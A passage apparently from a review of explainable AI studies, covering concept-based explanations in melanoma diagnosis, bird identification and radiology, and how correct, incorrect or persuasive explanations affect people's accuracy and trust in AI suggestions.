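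The clinicians' edits generally made the property scores more accurate, but not the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of their 93 edits changed the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections worked better, but those covered many properties or started with the most useful ones. The clinicians corrected two or three they happened to notice, and the model may have given those little weight. The study had no unaided group and no group that saw only the label, so it can't show whether the properties helped.

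*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for features dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Clinicians diagnosed images first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and then with the features it had found as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis, and to 73.2% with the features added. The second increase was not statistically significant, although the features raised clinicians' trust in the system by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%.

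A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a benefit. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 79.9% with the system's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with a named feature added (p = 0.013). The new system showed only the feature it detected with the highest confidence, whereas the old one listed every feature it detected. This fits the finding that people cope better with short lists, but the new classifier was also more accurate and participants had fewer questions to answer, either of which could explain the benefit.

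The order of the phases weakens this result. Every dermatologist saw the images first without the features and then with them, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the images a second time. The researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely remember individual medical images, but that evidence comes from radiology.

The follow-up also can't show that the help comes from deciding through properties. To improve accuracy, the researchers gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so the diagnosis no longer had to pass through the features. A named feature can direct a doctor's attention to the right part of a mole even if it didn't determine the model's answer.

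### When a plain reason misleads

A model can label a photograph correctly but get some of its properties wrong. Bogani and colleagues counted the wrongly detected properties in correctly labelled photographs from the bird experiment. For people who couldn't edit, each wrong property multiplied the odds of accepting the label by 0.72, so one wrong property would lower a 90% chance of acceptance to about 87%. For people who could edit, the odds did not fall. The two effects differed significantly from each other, but neither was clear by itself, and the researchers present the analysis as exploratory.

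Doubting an answer because its stated reason is false is reasonable, and does harm only when the answer is right. People who don't know enough to spot the false reason are worse off. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds, especially non-experts. In another experiment, on architectural styles, wrong written reasons also left people worse at the task when they no longer had the AI's help.

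People are more likely to accept a wrong answer when the reason given for it is true. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was clinically correct. When the suggested finding was wrong but the written reason was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. The reader checks the reason against the X-ray, finds it accurate, and takes this as support for the diagnosis. The same could happen when an explanation correctly states that a sparrow has a white throat, but the bird belongs to the other species.

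Showing a heat map beside the sentence reduced the damage. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw both were 7.3 points more accurate than those who saw the sentence alone. Averaged over all cases, though, the four versions of the assistant did not differ significantly. A language model wrote these sentences after choosing the finding, so the results apply to plain wording rather than to property-based systems as such. A contrastive reason might help more, because it would make the reader consider the runner-up, but none of these experiments compared contrastive reasons with other kinds.

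Even a plainly worded explanation can lead people to trust a decision more than they should. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people predicting incomes and student outcomes followed the AI more often when they saw a neutrally worded explanation with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. Extremely persuasive wording did not increase this further. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained substantial errors.

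The first melanoma study measured whether clinicians trusted the system more when it was more reliable. They could see when the system's confidence in a diagnosis was low, yet their average trust was 6.96 in those cases and 6.95 when confidence was high. They also agreed with 67.9% of its wrong diagnoses when the features were shown, compared with 63% before, though this increase could be due to chance.

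Participants in these experiments could check a property only against the input in front of them. This can show that the input lacks the property, but not whether the model used the relevant part of the input to detect it. In Saralajew and colleagues' audit, blurring the relevant part of a bird hardly lowered the score for the property. A birdwatcher who confirms that the belly is striped could not tell that the model had inferred the stripes from the head.
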